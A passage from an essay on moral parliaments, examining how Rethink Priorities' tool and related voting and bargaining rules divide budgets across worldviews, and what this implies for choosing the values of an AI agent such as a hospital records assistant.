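Rethink Priorities concludes that no division of the money is clearly best for this parliament, since the rules give such different results. That seems right, but there are fewer separate disagreements than the table suggests. Under ranked-choice voting, delegates vote for projects rather than divisions of the budget, so one project always gets everything. Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining give similar results partly because both start by giving each worldview its own share of the money. A designer who treated them as independent support for spreading the money widely would be counting much the same idea twice.

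In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, Davis (2025), the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, tests the tool further by trying several ways of distributing credence among its worldviews. With the same credences and facts, depending on the rule, at least 75% of the money could go to global health, to animal welfare or to catastrophic risks. In one test with only consequentialist worldviews, adding a tenth project, on the worst methods of pest control, substantially changed the result under the Borda rule but made little difference under the others. Davis argues that nobody should be very confident that any one project is best, because the evidence for each rule is weak.

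### Raising one number tenfold

Some of the tool's most influential settings are not obviously moral. One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival so that governments will pass safety laws. By default, the tool sets the fund's scale at more than a thousand times that of the tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of the shrimp project. The fund still does poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting when every worldview has equal representation.

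When Rethink Priorities raised the scale tenfold, many more worldviews strongly favoured the fund, as did MEC and Nash bargaining, but approval voting still didn't. One worldview values only people who already exist, so increasing the value of the future could not change its assessment of the fund.

A factor of ten is well within the range reasonable people could defend. The right scale depends on how long humanity will last, how good people's lives will be, and whether a project that prevents one catastrophe should get credit for the whole future that follows or only part of it. Two people with identical moral views could give very different answers. Rethink Priorities concludes that, for the worldviews popular in effective altruism, the main factual uncertainties matter at least as much as the moral ones.

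This complicates the objection that a parliament merely relocates moral disagreement. Two utilitarians who disagree about the Cassandra Fund may find that their disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely humanity is to survive the century. The parliament hasn't settled their dispute, but they now know to look for evidence about extinction risk instead of debating utilitarianism.

Rethink Priorities' staff had trouble agreeing on the numbers. They spent many hours discussing which parameters to include and what values to give them, although the tool was mainly educational and little depended on the result. They often found several plausible ways to represent a worldview or project. People who had to live with an agent's decisions would probably find it even harder to agree.

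### The same delegates in other decisions

Rethink Priorities has since used the tool for more specific problems. Its *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* describes a parliament with six worldviews. One delegate gives priority to people in immediate danger, and another to people's freedom to make their own healthcare decisions. The same delegates divide money among projects on infectious disease, maternal health and global health. Experts estimate how far each project promotes each thing the delegates value, so nobody has to ask the delegates about every project.

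Five of the projects address COVID-19. Clatterbuck and colleagues start by assuming that every pound given to a project does the same amount of good. With equal seats, MEC then gives the whole budget to research on a new vaccine, because two delegates favour it so strongly. Maximin, which protects the least satisfied delegate, spreads the money very evenly. The Borda rule picks a campaign encouraging people to take existing vaccines. Approval voting divides the money between the two vaccine projects, although only half the delegates approve of that division.

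The results change if each further pound does less good than the last. Rethink Priorities reports that MEC then gives the vaccine projects only a slight majority of the money, and that maximin leans towards antiviral drugs for patients in hospital. Public health researchers could study how quickly the added benefit falls as spending on each project rises. A utilitarian and a libertarian who disagree about the budget could therefore settle at least one relevant question with data.

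If utilitarians and people who want to transform the health system get more seats, nearly all the rules favour vaccine research, because delegates who want it now hold more of the seats. The libertarian has no more reason to accept the result than before, so the designer shouldn't mistake it for a compromise.

Another parliament built with the tool divides money among projects for farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. Half the worldviews use estimates that put a shrimp's capacity for welfare at a fifth of a human's. The other half use estimates that are based only on features of the nervous system, such as the number of neurons, and put it below a thousandth. Worldviews with the higher estimates strongly favour shrimp and insects, while those with the lower estimates strongly favour chickens. Attitudes to risk make little difference to either result.

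When seats are equal, shrimp win under ranked-choice voting and the Borda rule, while chickens get all the money under maximin. If each worldview instead has its own share of the budget and can bargain, the delegates agree to move the money for fish to the other three groups. Donors who disagree about shrimp could accept moving the fish money. They would still disagree about how much a shrimp can suffer, which is a question about animal minds more than about ethics, and nobody can yet answer it with much confidence.

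### Can a relocated dispute be a smaller one?

Defenders of the parliament can point to progress in these cases. Nobody has to argue about D, because B is better on both theories. Delegates can find trades, like the one over fish or the one that made Jenny's two decisions easier to settle together. People can also state exactly what they still disagree about. If Ana and Ben use MEC, they know that any exchange rate between 0.80 and 1.26 leads them both to B, so they don't need to agree on a precise figure.

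A little evidence suggests that people find it useful to see choices laid out this way. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) quotes interviews with participants who had explored a tree of the choices behind an AI model's answers and compared it with ranking finished answers. One said that ranking hid the assumptions in each answer, while the tree made it easier to see where the model had gone wrong. Another had wanted the model to reduce harm as fast as possible, but decided after exploring the tree that the model should leave more of the choice to the user. These are a few people's comments on their own judgements, so they don't show that two people who disagree would move closer together.

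Greater exactness can also be misleading. The range from 0.80 to 1.26 assumes that B scores exactly 7 on both theories. If it scores 6.5, the range shrinks to a single exchange rate, and Ana and Ben disagree at any other. Nobody can measure the moral value of a compromise to the nearest half point, so Ana and Ben should treat their agreement as fragile. The hospital developers, with their 26-fold range, have more reason to rely on theirs.

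Percentages of runs are even less reliable. B wins outright in 8 of the 14 results for Ana and Ben, but a designer could raise that fraction by adding more bargaining rules like the ones already in the table. She should therefore report which options survive under which settings, without treating the number of runs an option wins as a measure of how likely it is to be right.

A developer who favours a particular outcome can also misuse the procedure. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that when AI generates large numbers of alternative analyses, researchers can pick the results they wanted. A developer who wants the hospital agent to release the records could try five hundred constitutions and publish one that does. This would be harder if she had to publish the list of constitutions before running any of them, and every result afterwards.

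Whoever writes the list still influences the results. Rethink Priorities says it chose the default scales so that worldviews would rank the projects in intuitive ways. This is sensible in a teaching tool, but it builds the designers' expectations about the rankings into the results. Experts have similar influence in the healthcare parliament. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that the "worst off" could mean the poorest people, the sickest, or those whom society has historically marginalised. An expert who estimates how much a project helps the worst off has to choose among these meanings, and so makes a moral judgement that the delegates never see. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking several experts to see whether their judgements agree, which would reveal disagreements among the experts but not an assumption they all share.

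*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes an alternative in which people choose the principles for AI through discussion and voting, so that the principles have their active endorsement as well as a justification. Patients could choose the hospital agent's settings this way, or at least the range of settings to test. The hospital would still have to decide which patients take part and whether future patients have a representative, so Seth Baum's point that social choice can't settle its own terms applies here too.

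A simpler safeguard is to let anyone affected add a setting to the list, with a reason that doesn't mention the result, and to let no one delete another person's setting. This would make the list harder for the developer to control, but a few extreme settings could make almost any agreement look fragile. If a patient adds an exchange rate on which one betrayal outweighs any amount of welfare, refusal remains a possible result alongside asking for consent. The developer may think that rate is absurd, but she would have to argue with the patient about rights to justify leaving it out.

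Clatterbuck and colleagues' software can't properly represent moral views that include an absolute prohibition, because it adds up the different things a worldview values. They think other formal methods could help. Until a designer adopts one, a patient who believes that nobody may ever release her records without permission could run the decision under every available setting and find none that expresses her view.
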